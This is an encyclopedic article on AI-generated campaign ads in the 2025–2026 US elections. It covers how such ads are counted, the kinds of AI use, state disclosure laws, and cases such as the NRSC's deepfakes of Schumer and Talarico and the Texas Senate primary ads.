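# AI-generated campaign ads in the 2026 US midterm elections

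## What counts as an AI-generated campaign ad

In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the Republican Party's campaign arm for US Senate races, released an online video featuring a lifelike AI-generated double of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for Senate in Texas. The double faces the camera, recites posts that Talarico wrote years earlier and adds approving remarks ("So true") while the words "AI-generated" appear on the screen, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*.

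An AI-generated campaign ad is an election ad whose makers used generative AI to create, or substantially alter, some of its pictures, video or voices. *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) defines generative AI as machine learning that uses patterns in enormous sets of training data to create original text, audio, images or video in response to a user's prompt. Candidates, parties and other political groups ran such ads from the autumn of 2025 until the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, when Americans voted for the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most state governors. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting these ads (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

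Most of what campaigns do with AI falls outside this definition. In a survey of campaign professionals by the newsletter Anchor Change, 87% used AI at least several times a week, but mainly for research, news monitoring and drafting. If a chatbot drafts a script and a person reads it on camera, the ad does not count as AI-generated.

### Why the counts differ

Nobody has a complete list of AI-generated campaign ads. The federal government and many states don't require labels, so researchers have to find the ads themselves, and their counts depend on where they look.

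The most widely cited count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks US political advertising. Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), published in May, explains that staff followed news reports about AI-generated ads, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer (a written or spoken statement in the ad that it uses AI) and watched for fake footage of real people. These methods may miss an unlabelled ad that uses AI for something inconspicuous, such as a street scene. At that point the project's coders had only just begun to check ads for AI. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes how, by September, coders were flagging suspect visuals for the team to confirm. By then the list had grown from 33 ads to at least 164. Some of that growth probably came from closer checking,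 but it is unclear how much.

Counts also depend on what they include. A New York University team reported in Brookings' *When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections* (2025) that it had found 71 examples of AI in political communication around the 2024 election, including Donald Trump's social media posts and a voter pamphlet. Purdue University researchers, who also included posts by ordinary users, found just under 500 going back to 2017. Neither figure is comparable with a count of election ads. Platform labels, the notices that sites such as Facebook or YouTube add beside an ad, were less helpful than one might expect. The New York team had to search Meta's and Google's ad archives by eye for a small grey line reading "digitally created", because the data they could export had no field for it.

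*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the Wesleyan list as videos made "at least partly" with AI, so the bar for inclusion is low. For each ad on the list, the project uses a spending estimate from AdImpact, a commercial ad-tracking firm. If a thirty-second ad contains one AI-made handshake and is otherwise ordinary footage, the whole budget for showing it counts toward the total. The dollar figures therefore measure spending on ads that contain AI, even though the AI itself may have cost very little.

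### Four uses of AI

A deepfake is realistic AI-made video or audio of a real person doing or saying something they didn't do or say. In the 2026 ads, that person was usually an opponent. Deepfakes vary in how much they invent. The NRSC's deepfake of Talarico faked the performance but took most of the words from real posts. In February 2026, the Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, went further. It took real footage of Governor Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, and added AI-made clips in which she appears to promise "commie socialist Marxism", as The Express Tribune (2026) reported. Some deepfakes don't rely on words. One ad in the race for governor of Maine, which the Wesleyan Media Project gives as an example, showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back.

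Careful viewers can disagree about how much of a deepfake is invented. Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, ran an ad in which a fake Talarico delivers a monologue rewriting the Book of Genesis. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, writes that the ad puts Talarico's real remarks in an unbelievable setting, while Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated.

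A cloned voice is AI-made speech that imitates a particular person. Deepfake videos often include one, but it can also be used alone, in a radio spot or a phone call. A forensic expert who examined the NRSC video for CNN reporter Dale called it "hyper-realistic" but noticed that the sound and picture were slightly out of sync, a clue that listeners don't have when there is only audio. Sponsors can also use a synthetic voice that imitates nobody, for instance as a narrator, which makes the ad AI-generated but not a deepfake.

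Other ads are obvious cartoons or parodies. OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, gives the example of an AI-generated video that Mike Rogers, a Republican running for Senate in Michigan, released of himself as a superhero who fights crime and rescues a cat. But parody and deepfake overlap, because viewers who recognize that a scene is fake can still believe a false claim it makes. In June 2026 a conservative group named Citizens for Sanity published an ad in which a lifelike Talarico, in a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music*, sings a version of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. In the lyrics he favours "changing the gender of all your offspring", but Talarico had said that same month that he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors, as Tuquero (2026) pointed out in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*.

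The least conspicuous use of AI is to make backgrounds, such as a crowd, a street, a factory floor, or the handshake that Rogelberg mentions as a replacement for stock footage. When an ad attributes invented words to Talarico, he can deny having said them and reporters can look for the original, but an invented crowd contains no real person who could object. Viewers are also used to actors and library footage in political ads, so they don't expect a generic shot of a diner to show a real event. Detection therefore depends on visual errors, which should become rarer as the technology grows, in the words of The Texas Tribune (2026), "more accessible and realistic". Michael Franz, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, said that his team can catch the obvious deepfakes but "we miss less obvious uses of AI".

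This is a reason to be cautious about any claim about what the ads were typically for. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026), campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents. That may be true of the ads people noticed. But a fake of an opponent draws complaints and headlines, while an AI-generated sunrise behind a candidate draws neither, so the known ads would lean towards attacks even if the ads as a whole did not.

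### How the ads reach people

Sponsors of broadcast television and radio ads buy time from stations. Connected TV (CTV) ads are streamed to a television set through a device such as an Apple TV or a PlayStation, a set-top box, or a smart-TV app such as Hulu or YouTube. Paid digital ads run on sites like Facebook, Google, Snapchat and X. A campaign can also post a video ad on its own account without paying to distribute it.

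People often say that an ad "aired" in all of these cases, although the word comes from broadcasting. The same video file is now distributed through every channel, and the Wesleyan Media Project itself writes of ads "aired on broadcast television, CTV and digital venues". Other terms are no more exact. Dale called the NRSC's Talarico video an "online ad" and the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026) called it a "digital ad", but readers can't tell from either term whether the NRSC paid to distribute it.

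An unpaid post adds nothing to a spending total, however many people watch it. The Citizens for Sanity ads appeared on the group's X profile and also received about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, according to Tuquero. An impression is one appearance on one screen, so the number of people who saw the ads there was presumably smaller. Some ads also reach people through news coverage, an audience that no ad tracker measures. The Wesleyan project names television, CTV and digital venues in its AI count, but not radio, so the count could miss a radio ad that uses a cloned voice.

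### Sponsors and state laws

The sponsor of an ad is whoever paid for it or published it. That can be a candidate's campaign, a party committee such as the NRSC, or an outside group, which buys election ads but is not a candidate's campaign. Many outside groups are political action committees (PACs), which raise money to influence elections and, as Dale Leal notes, face looser spending and reporting rules than campaigns do. A group's type is not always clear. Tuquero calls Citizens for Sanity a nonprofit, while the Washington Examiner calls it a Republican PAC. Low costs have allowed more sponsors to make AI-generated ads. Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Tuquero that falsehoods of this sort would once have required "a full movie studio", and the Loudoun County ads came from a local party committee.

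Federal law did not regulate AI in these ads, which left the matter to the states. More than 30 had passed a law on it by June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. Most chose a disclosure law, which permits political deepfakes or AI-generated ads if they carry a disclaimer. A prohibition law bans certain political deepfakes, in some states even when the sponsor labels them. Either type may apply only during a pre-election window, a set number of days before the vote. Texas, for example, bans political deepfakes in the last 30 days, so its ban for the November election did not cover ads from June. Zelly Martin, a communication researcher at the University of Tampa, doubted that starting so late could help much, since "a lot of the damage" would already have happened by then.

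### The starting point in 2024

The Wesleyan Media Project detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. The best-known use of AI in that election was a robocall, an automated call with a recorded message, that New Hampshire voters received in January 2024. A voice resembling President Joe Biden's urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A street magician from New Orleans had made the audio for a political consultant, and said that it took 20 minutes and cost $1. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telecommunications, declared AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal.

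Many people expected a flood of AI-generated content in the 2024 election, but it did not come. *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024), published that December, collected the explanations. People who wanted to mislead voters had managed well with text posts, old footage out of context and "cheap fakes", which are genuine recordings edited deceptively without AI. Politicians with large followings could spread a false claim by repeating it. Technology companies had also put up barriers. Meta required advertisers to disclose AI in political ads, and OpenAI barred campaigns from using its services and blocked images of real people.

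These explanations have different implications for later elections. AI might stay unnecessary if it was unnecessary in 2024, but if company rules and caution held it back, the calm would last only as long as those limits did. The New York University team thought the verdict was premature because there was too little data. They had asked political consultants for examples of their AI work and received very few. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agreed that the feared catastrophe had not happened but warned against mistaking that for stability.

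The best evidence on why campaigns held back from using generative AI is Jackson and Harper's *Promise and Peril*, a November 2025 study published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US policy group. Tuquero's June 2026 article cites it for campaigns' wariness of the technology. Jackson and Harper interviewed 20 people between October and December 2024, ten before the election and ten after, including consultants and AI vendors from both parties and technology industry staff. They found that campaigns feared a bad reaction from the press and the public. Harper later told Route Fifty (*AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns*, 2025) that campaigns had mainly restrained themselves, because staff and consultants believed voters would punish a candidate who made deepfakes.

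Twenty interviews is a small sample, and consultants have an obvious interest in describing themselves as restrained. Still, their account fits the campaigns' few public uses of AI. Three presidential candidates offered voters chatbot versions of themselves, and Shamaine Daniels, a candidate in Pennsylvania, used a fully synthetic robocaller. Jackson and Harper noted that most misuse came from people outside the campaigns.

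This kind of restraint depends on what campaigns believe about voters, and by the time the study came out Harper thought that belief was "crumbling". He pointed to the AI videos that the White House and President Trump had posted, some of them mocking protesters and opponents, which some but not all people condemned. Isabel Linzer, a CDT analyst, made the same point to Tuquero in June 2026, calling the administration's use of AI imagery "a really normalizing force". Consultants' views had also shifted. In the American Association of Political Consultants' *2026 Member Survey*, released in March, 76% of members thought AI had played a significant or moderate role in campaigns over the past year, up from 52% in 2025. Most still used it for internal tasks.

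## The first ads outside Texas, autumn 2025 to February 2026

Campaigns spent almost nothing on AI-generated ads in 2024. The first candidate to spend heavily on one was Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman then running for governor of New Jersey. In April 2025 he released "Born Fighter", in which a muscular, AI-generated Gottheimer boxes Donald Trump. Blackburn and Fox (2025), in *New Jersey’s new and controversial frontier in campaign advertising*, reported that AI had produced about 80% of the ad and that no campaign had spent as much on an AI-generated ad. NBC News put the cost of the airtime in the millions. The ad ran on broadcast television and streaming services around New York and Philadelphia. It opened with a small disclaimer, "AI generated imagery", and closed with the words "AI generated. Tax cuts are real", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Candidates for NJ governor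 are using AI in their ads* (2025).

Neither notice identified the fake pictures. The boxing match is obviously fake, but the ad also shows Gottheimer outside the Capitol with Bill Clinton and Barack Obama, which is more plausible because he had worked for Clinton. His campaign did not answer when Blackburn and Fox asked which images were real. *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) described the ad as new in April 2026, but it was a year old by then and came from the 2025 primary, not the midterms.

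In the Republican primary for the same office, Bill Spadea, a former radio host, used a cloned voice to attack his rival Jack Ciattarelli. The voice reads out criticism of Trump that Ciattarelli had written in 2015, while a faint line of text appears on screen: "Actual quotes from Jack Ciattarelli. Voice recording using AI." Ciattarelli's campaign was outraged. Spadea's campaign manager replied that Ciattarelli was "NOT disputing that those words are actually his". In October 2025, the same argument was used to defend a much more realistic fake.

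### Andrew Cuomo's ads in New York

Andrew Cuomo, a former governor of New York, ran for mayor of New York City in 2025, first as a Democrat and then as an independent after Zohran Mamdani beat him in the primary. His first ad of the general election, released at the start of October, showed AI-generated versions of him driving a subway train, trading on the stock exchange and washing the windows of a skyscraper. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) said that people who spend time online would immediately recognize the scenes as AI. Mamdani replied, in a statement Gizmodo reprinted, that Cuomo had made the ad "the same way he wrote his housing policy: with AI". Cuomo's campaign had used AI on its housing plan.

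Company rules were one explanation for the quiet election of 2024, and by October 2025 several companies had relaxed them. For the Columbia Journalism Review article, the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked six AI image and video generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, allowed almost anything. Meta's generator refused only requests for Taylor Swift. ChatGPT produced images of about half of the figures, including all the New York mayoral candidates, while OpenAI's new video app, Sora, remained highly restricted. The test didn't involve ads or show which tools campaigns used, but a campaign refused by one company's generator could evidently try another's.

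On 22 October, about 20 minutes into a mayoral debate, Cuomo's campaign posted a two-minute video called "Criminals for Zohran Mamdani" on social media, according to PoliticsNY's *Cuomo faces backlash* (2025). A fake Mamdani eats rice with his hands. AI-generated supporters, including a shoplifter in a keffiyeh, a pimp and a drunk driver, explain why they back him, and at the end he releases a crowd of criminals from a jail cell. The campaign deleted the video within minutes, but a reporter reposted it. Cuomo's spokesman, Rich Azzopardi, blamed a junior staffer for posting an unapproved draft, according to TheWrap's *Cuomo Attacked for AI-Made Mamdani Ad With ‘Racist’ Imagery*.

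The video carried an AI label, according to the technology news site 404 Media. Cuomo's critics called the video racist and Islamophobic rather than deceptive, so the label did not help him much. Reports differ on whether Mamdani called the ad "just disgusting". Fox News reported that he did, but in TheWrap's more detailed account he was responding to a radio interview in which Cuomo laughed along as the host said that Mamdani would cheer another attack like 11 September.

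### The NRSC's deepfake of Chuck Schumer

On 17 October 2025, in the third week of a partial federal government shutdown, the NRSC posted a 30-second video on X and YouTube. An AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, repeats "Every day gets better for us" and grins. Schumer was not up for election in 2026, so the NRSC was attacking the party through its leader.

Schumer had really said the sentence, to the news site Punchbowl News. But Punchbowl published only text, as NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) pointed out, so the NRSC had to invent his voice, face and mood. In the article, Schumer went on to explain that Democrats had prepared for a fight over health care and had not given in to threats. The ad leaves this out. It makes his remark about political advantage sound like delight in other people's hardship by adding real footage of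 military service members waiting at a food bank, which Associated Press (2025) described, and a narrator who says that Democrats "love" what the shutdown is doing.

The disclaimer was a small transparent watermark in the corner reading "AI GENERATED", and YouTube added its own label. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that people scrolling through their feeds would notice the watermark. Joanna Rodriguez, the NRSC's communications director, told NPR, "These are Chuck Schumer's own words." On X she wrote, "Adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose." Schumer's office gave NPR no comment.

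Reporters at right-leaning outlets were among the critics. Ramsey Touchberry of the Washington Examiner had not seen the NRSC fake a video of an opponent before and called it a slippery slope. The committee's earlier AI-generated ads, including one against Janet Mills, Maine's governor and a Senate candidate, had drawn only a few thousand views. The Schumer video had almost 500,000 views on X by that afternoon, according to the news site NOTUS. That gave the committee a reason to try again, as it did with Talarico in March.

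### A school board race in Ohio

On 28 October, eleven days after the Schumer ad, three school board candidates in suburban Columbus posted an AI-generated video of their opponents on their joint Facebook page. Board president Chris Boso and his allies Steve Feucht and Jason Gocha were running against Camile Peterson, Chelsea Alkire and Kelly Dillon for three seats on the board of South-Western City Schools, a district of about 21,000 students. They animated photographs of the three women and scripted them saying that they don't stand for the Pledge of Allegiance, that teachers should get a million-percent raise and that they need the votes of "crazy libs".

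The video included a disclosure that it was AI-generated, and Boso defended it on that basis in WOSU's *AI-generated video sparks concerns in contentious South Western City Schools' election* (2025), saying, "We're not out there deceiving people." He said he wanted to get the other side's views out and that the post wasn't meant to be mean-spirited. Dillon, a professor of media studies who was also teaching her students about the video, considered it defamation and did not rule out suing.

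The women, whom local Democrats had backed, won all three seats on 4 November (Shillcock, 2025, *Dillon, Alkire and Peterson win election for three seats*). The result can't show whether the video lost the men votes, won them votes or had no effect, because the Ohio Republican Party had mailed out the same accusations and there were other disputes in the race, including one over the school district's payments to a lawyer.

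### Mike Collins and Jon Ossoff in Georgia

The first prominent deepfake in a 2026 Senate race appeared on 10 November 2025. Mike Collins, a Republican congressman seeking his party's nomination in Georgia, released a video of the Democratic incumbent, Jon Ossoff, through an X account called Mike Collins War Room, according to AccessWDUN's *Rep. Collins unveils AI ad criticizing Sen. Ossoff over government shutdown*. The fake Ossoff says he has just voted to keep the government shut down. He says he has heard that this will hurt farmers but wouldn't know, because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram". He adds that people who receive food aid don't come to his fundraisers in New York or California, "so who cares?"

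The ad referred to a real vote, but every word of the speech was invented. Collins's campaign built the image from Ossoff's official Senate portrait, which gave it a convincing suit and lapel pin. The ad carried a small AI disclaimer, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025) found that a caption covered it on a phone. To see it, viewers had to open the video full screen and then tap again to clear the caption.

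Collins did not apologize, and his campaign said it would be "at the forefront" of new tactics that could get past "lopsided legacy media coverage". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution then asked the leading Senate campaigns to pledge not to use deepfakes that misattribute or fabricate opponents' words or actions to mislead voters. Only Ossoff's campaign agreed, according to the newspaper's *Ossoff pledges not to use deepfake campaign videos, while Collins digs in* (2025). Collins's campaign promised to keep using "all methods permissible under the law". An aide to Derek Dooley, one of Collins's Republican rivals, mocked the video as a distraction.

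Georgia's House of Representatives had twice passed a bill to require clear disclosure and ban deceptive AI videos in the last 60 days before an election, but it died in the state Senate both times. The bill's two leading sponsors had endorsed Collins. Ossoff had warned a Senate hearing in 2023 that anyone could use AI to show a candidate "making statements we never made".

### Brian Shortsleeve and Maura Healey in Massachusetts

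On 20 January 2026 Governor Maura Healey of Massachusetts, a Democrat, launched her re-election campaign. The same day Brian Shortsleeve, one of three Republicans competing to face her, posted a parody radio ad on Instagram in a cloned version of her voice. The voice proudly announces her campaign and then lists failures: high electricity rates "thanks to me", more than 5,000 employers closed and last place among the 50 states for job growth. The caption said this was how one of her ads might sound "if she was honest". WBUR's *Republican candidate for Mass. governor uses AI-assisted ad in unregulated landscape* (2026) quotes much of the script.

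The ad carried no AI disclaimer, and Massachusetts had no law requiring one. When reporters asked, the campaign confirmed that it had used AI. Shortsleeve's spokesperson, Holly Robichaud, called the ad a parody but added that there was "nothing funny or fake about its substance". Healey's campaign left the reply to the state Democratic Party, whose chairman, Steve Kerrigan, said that Shortsleeve "should stop lying to voters".

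Shortsleeve also released AI-generated videos of Healey as the Grinch and of her hissing with red eyes. These had no explicit disclaimers either, according to *AI-generated ads are trickling into political campaigns, sparking big worries* (NBC News, 2026). NBC News counted at least 15 AI-generated ads since November 2025, which excludes the earlier Schumer, Cuomo and Ohio videos.

### The Loudoun County Republicans and Abigail Spanberger in Virginia

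In February 2026 the Republican committee of Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, released three AI-generated ads against Abigail Spanberger, who had become the state's governor in January and was not on the ballot that year. *Republican Committee Published Fake AI Campaign Video* (Thompson, 2026) examines a video that the committee posted on X on 23 February, presumably one of the three. The video lists nine charges against her, from taxing dog walkers to "Hates God", and shows a fake Spanberger setting fire to a painting of Jesus. In the last scene the fake Spanberger smiles and promises to make life more affordable, respect the Constitution and "definitely never take your guns".

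Thompson traced the moving images to two photographs from 2023, one of them Spanberger's official congressional portrait, and spotted a flagpole that suddenly appears in the background. The ad with the "commie socialist Marxism" line must be slightly later, because its real footage comes from Spanberger's televised reply to Trump's State of the Union address on 24 February. In that ad's invented speech, she also talks of "free stuff for illegals, gun grabs and erasing gender norms". Neither Thompson nor The Express Tribune mentions an AI disclaimer on these ads. The committee did not reply to Reuters, whose report The Express Tribune republished, and Spanberger's spokesperson declined to comment.

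### Real words and invented words

Campaigns & Elections' *Consultants Reckon With the Rise of the ‘Deep-Not-So-Fake’* cites the Schumer and Healey ads as examples of a single trend, the imitation of people's voices and likenesses, often without their permission. The Schumer ad used a sentence from an interview that viewers could look up, but Healey had never said anything like the words attributed to her. Sponsors who use a target's real words have a better defence than those who write a script.

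It is still only a partial defence. Jim Samuel, who directs an informatics programme at Rutgers University, objected to Spadea's ad, saying that "How a thing is said is as important as what was said". A written sentence can be read as rueful, sarcastic or matter-of-fact, and whoever makes the deepfake chooses the tone. Spadea's ad also did not mention that Ciattarelli's statement was ten years old, and newly generated audio makes an old opinion seem current.

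Narrators in attack ads have long read opponents' quotes in a sinister voice without being accused of forgery, because viewers know the narrator is not the opponent and attribute the tone to the ad. But when Schumer himself appears to grin, viewers attribute the grin to him. Farid told NPR that the NRSC could have shown a picture of Schumer with the quote printed over it, "as is often done". Voters would then have received the same quotation without the performance that AI added. The ad's use of Schumer's "own words" does not justify that performance.

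Real quotations can also make the invented lines beside them more believable. KION reported that a source familiar with the NRSC's thinking defended the "real words" in the Talarico video but had no comment on its invented asides.

The ads with invented scripts differ in how much of their content can be checked. The fake Healey mostly recites checkable figures, which Robichaud was willing to defend. The false part is her confession that she knows all this and is proud of it. The fake Ossoff says almost nothing that can be checked beyond his vote. The rest is contempt for farmers and poor people, which Collins's campaign made up and which Ossoff can deny but not disprove. Schumer's grin is similar in this respect, although that ad quotes him.

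### Whether the ads were satire

An ad can work as satire only if the audience realizes that the target didn't say or do what it shows. That is easy to tell with Shortsleeve's Grinch and red-eyed Healey, but the cloned voice he used is harder to judge. Deehan (2026), in *AI-generated attack ads are already slopping up Mass. races*, found it "pretty obviously artificial", whereas NHPR's *AI campaign ad tests limits of 'deepfakes' in Massachusetts elections* (2026) described an "almost imperceptible robotic tinge". Shortsleeve's communications director told NBC News that the campaign discloses AI when a depiction is "not obvious to a reasonable viewer". If reporters can't agree on what is obvious, that policy leaves the decision to the campaign. The script soon becomes absurd, and the caption shows that it is a joke, but someone who hears only a few seconds of a copied clip may miss both.

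Collins's campaign did not call the Ossoff video satire in its published statements, and that would have been hard to argue. An Atlanta Journal-Constitution columnist first heard of the video from a friend who was amazed that Ossoff would say such things, and the columnist thought the exaggerated lines left its authenticity unclear. This is one anecdote, but it shows a viewer believing the speech was real, or at least not ruling it out. Hurt and Skeet (2025), two ethicists at Santa Clara University, treated the ad as disinformation in *AI Fuels a new Wave of Political Lies*.

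The million-percent raise in the Ohio video was plainly a joke, but the line about the Pledge of Allegiance was a factual accusation. Boso told WOSU that Dillon had refused to stand for the pledge until she began her campaign. Dillon said she always stands and challenged her opponents to produce evidence. The video's AI label did not indicate whether the accusation was true.

The Loudoun committee offered no defence, so any claim to satire has to rest on the ads themselves. Nobody is likely to believe that a governor burned a painting of Jesus on camera. The closing promise about guns is also a sarcastic joke, but it sounds like an ordinary campaign pledge to anyone who hasn't watched the 46 seconds before it. Thompson's fact-check examined whether Spanberger had published it herself. The ad with the State of the Union footage is more troubling because it alternates real and fake clips. *Governor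 Abigail Spanberger Delivers Democratic Response* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2026) contains her prepared remarks, so anyone could compare them with the ad, but probably few people did. Tiffany Hsu, a New York Times reporter who covers disinformation, told Glueck in *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* that voters form impressions quickly and don't often return for a fact-check.

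### Democratic uses of AI

Hsu called AI "an equal-opportunity technology". In the summer of 2025, a Democrat running for the upstate New York seat of Republican congresswoman Elise Stefanik mocked her with AI-generated video. In March 2026, Jesse Jackson Jr., a Democrat seeking to return to Congress from Illinois, released an endorsement from former congressman Bobby Rush that used AI to strengthen Rush's voice, which had been weakened by cancer. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) also cites Cuomo as evidence that Republicans were not the only ones using AI this way, although he was running as an independent by then.

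The best-known Democrat to use AI videos was Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who answered Trump's with his own, including some that portrayed JD Vance as oafish. These were social media posts rather than ads in a 2026 race. They were in tension with a law Newsom signed in 2024 requiring platforms to remove deceptive election content.

Both parties used AI, but the known Democratic ads mostly showed the candidate or a willing supporter. The Stefanik ad is an exception, and there may be others in local races that reporters missed. For the article in The Express Tribune, Reuters reviewed publicly available ads and found that Republicans used AI more often. The National Democratic Training Committee discouraged the candidates it trains from making deepfakes of their opponents, and by late March the Democrats' national campaign committees had not followed the NRSC in making them.

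## The Texas Senate primaries and runoff, December 2025 to May 2026

In the Republican primary for US Senate in Texas, Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, and Wesley Hunt, a congressman from Houston, challenged John Cornyn, who was seeking a fifth term. The main Democratic candidates were Jasmine Crockett, a congresswoman from Dallas, and James Talarico, a state representative from Austin and Presbyterian seminarian. Cornyn, Paxton and Crockett released AI-generated ads. Hunt and Talarico appear in the known ads only as targets.

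Both parties held their primaries on 3 March 2026. Talarico beat Crockett in the Democratic primary. In the Republican primary, Cornyn finished first, Paxton second and Hunt a distant third. No candidate won a majority, so Cornyn and Paxton went to a runoff on 26 May, which Paxton won.

### Babies and monsters

On 11 December 2025 Crockett posted a video on Facebook in which an AI-generated baby version of her accuses a baby Donald Trump of rigging Texas elections. It came from Diaper Diplomacy, a YouTube channel that uses AI to portray politicians as children. On YouTube it carried the label "Altered or synthetic content". The Texas Tribune included it in a review of candidates' AI ads, but it is a borderline campaign ad if Crockett only shared the channel's work.

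Cornyn also posted obvious cartoons in a "Halloween Special", which presumably dates from October 2025, before Crockett's video. One showed Talarico as "Taxula", a vampire in a suit clutching a tax bill. Another showed Beto O'Rourke, a former Democratic congressman, as "Franken-Beto", a stitched-together monster powered by "California Mandates". A third showed Colin Allred, who ran for the Democratic nomination before suspending his campaign, as a green witch brewing "Bidenomics".

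### Paxton's dance ad

On 16 January 2026 Paxton released a 39-second ad in which AI-generated versions of Cornyn and Crockett dance together. They two-step in cowboy boots in a honky-tonk, do the "Senate Swing" in business clothes and perform the "Washington Waltz" outside the Capitol while lawmakers sway around them. The Dallas Observer's *AI Jasmine Crockett Two-Steps With John Cornyn in New Ken Paxton Attack* traced the joke to a 2024 interview in which Cornyn said that it is hard to pass bills without a "dance partner" and that he had offered to be Crockett's.

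The ad mixes the dancing with real clips of the two complimenting each other. The narrator says, "Publicly, they're opponents. Privately, they're perfectly in step." The real clips show two colleagues being polite about each other in public, and only the AI footage shows a private alliance. Cornyn had also repeatedly criticized Crockett.

In the last seconds, tiny white text says that AI generated some of the video and that it "is satire that does not represent real events". People who scroll past before then won't see it. Paxton did not have to include a disclaimer, because a 2025 bill to require them for AI had died in the Texas Senate. The Dallas Observer thought the notice easy to miss but doubted that anyone would need it. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, was less confident about parodies in general, telling The Texas Tribune that "lots of people mistake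 parody for actual content" because they are busy and scrolling quickly.

The ad used Crockett to attack someone else, but she seemed pleased. "Thanks for keeping me on the airwaves, at no cost to me," she said, according to Style Magazine's *AI Attack Ad Escalates Texas Senate Primary as Crockett Responds*. Her campaign complained about the message rather than the technology, saying that the ad attacked her for working with Republicans on opioids and hunger. Cornyn objected to the AI, telling CBS Texas that the ad was "absolutely silly" and "pathetic", and that people who see a phony AI ad will conclude that "the whole thing's phony, including the message".

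### Cornyn's "show dog" ad

Cornyn's campaign released an AI-generated attack ad on the day he made those remarks, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *John Cornyn’s Campaign Uses Very Tactic He Called ‘Phony’ The Same Day*. That was a Monday, presumably 19 January, but The Texas Tribune says Cornyn posted the video on 21 January. In the 30-second digital ad, a fake Wesley Hunt poses in various scenes with an AI-generated Pomeranian. The ad calls him a "show dog", and a narrator repeats "that dog won't hunt" between claims that he is not conservative enough.

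Unlike Paxton's ad, this one had no AI disclaimer, and its images were more convincing. Paxton's dancers move like cartoon characters and some people behind them have no faces, but the fake Hunt could pass for the real one at a glance. Few viewers would believe the joke that Hunt campaigned with a Pomeranian, but they might still mistake individual shots for real footage.

When the Daily Caller News Foundation asked about the word "phony", Cornyn spokesman Matt Mackowiak said the only phony thing was Hunt's claim to be a Trump-style Republican. Hunt said he found most AI ads "pretty entertaining" and encouraged Cornyn to use more AI because it made him look younger.

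### Crockett's crowd

On 8 February Crockett released "Texans don't back down. We rise.", an ad that presents her as a "warrior" and a "champion" for Texas voters. Its last image shows her in front of a huge crowd. Crockett and the people next to her are sharp, but some of the crowd's faces and bodies are blurred. People on social media accused her of inventing her supporters. Gemini, Google's chatbot, identified the image as made with Google's AI.

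Her campaign replied that the ad had taken "hundreds of hours of real craft and collaboration between creatives and union labor", but did not say whether it had used AI.

Unlike most AI-generated backgrounds, a crowd implies support for the candidate. Campaigns photograph their rallies to show that support, so a viewer who sees Crockett surrounded by Texans may reasonably conclude that they turned up. As far as the reports show, there was no AI disclaimer. Crockett also had few other ways to look strong. Talarico had spent $6.6 million on advertising, 19 times as much as she had, according to AdImpact figures reported by Daily Caller News Foundation. He had also pushed for legislation to regulate AI-generated political ads.

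### Kat Wall's parody of Angelia Orr

AI was also used in a Republican primary for the Texas House of Representatives. Kat Wall, who was challenging Representative Angelia Orr, published a YouTube video with deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. The video uses cloned voices and manipulated footage of Orr to mock her voting record and present her as an ally of foreign adversaries. At the very end, the narrator says, "This ad is a parody using AI video tools."

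A spoken disclaimer is harder to overlook than tiny text, though again only for people who watch to the end. Wall's spokesperson acknowledged that AI can deceive voters but said the campaign had "safeguards": it labels AI clearly, uses it only for points it can document, and cites its sources so viewers can check them. These rules would keep an invented vote out of an ad, but they help less with the suggestion that a state legislator sides with Putin, because no document could confirm or refute that.

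### How The Texas Tribune identified AI

Most of what is known about the ads before the primary comes from a review that The Texas Tribune published on 19 February. Its reporter, Lucía Gardel, looked at five months of Facebook and YouTube ads by candidates for high-profile offices. The review would have missed ads by outside groups and any that ran only on television or X. The Cornyn, Paxton and Crockett campaigns either did not reply or declined to comment, so Gardel had to rely on the videos themselves to judge whether unlabelled ads used AI.

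Much of the evidence was visual. In the Hunt ad, she noted blurred signs, an oddly folded American flag, unnatural movements and an "excessively polished" look. The Talarico vampire had distorted fingers. Such clues are suggestive, but ordinary video compression also blurs faces, and Crockett's video was too poor in quality to settle whether her crowd was real. Visual clues also go out of date. A Texas Tribune guide for voters warned that AI used to draw hands badly but now usually gets them right.

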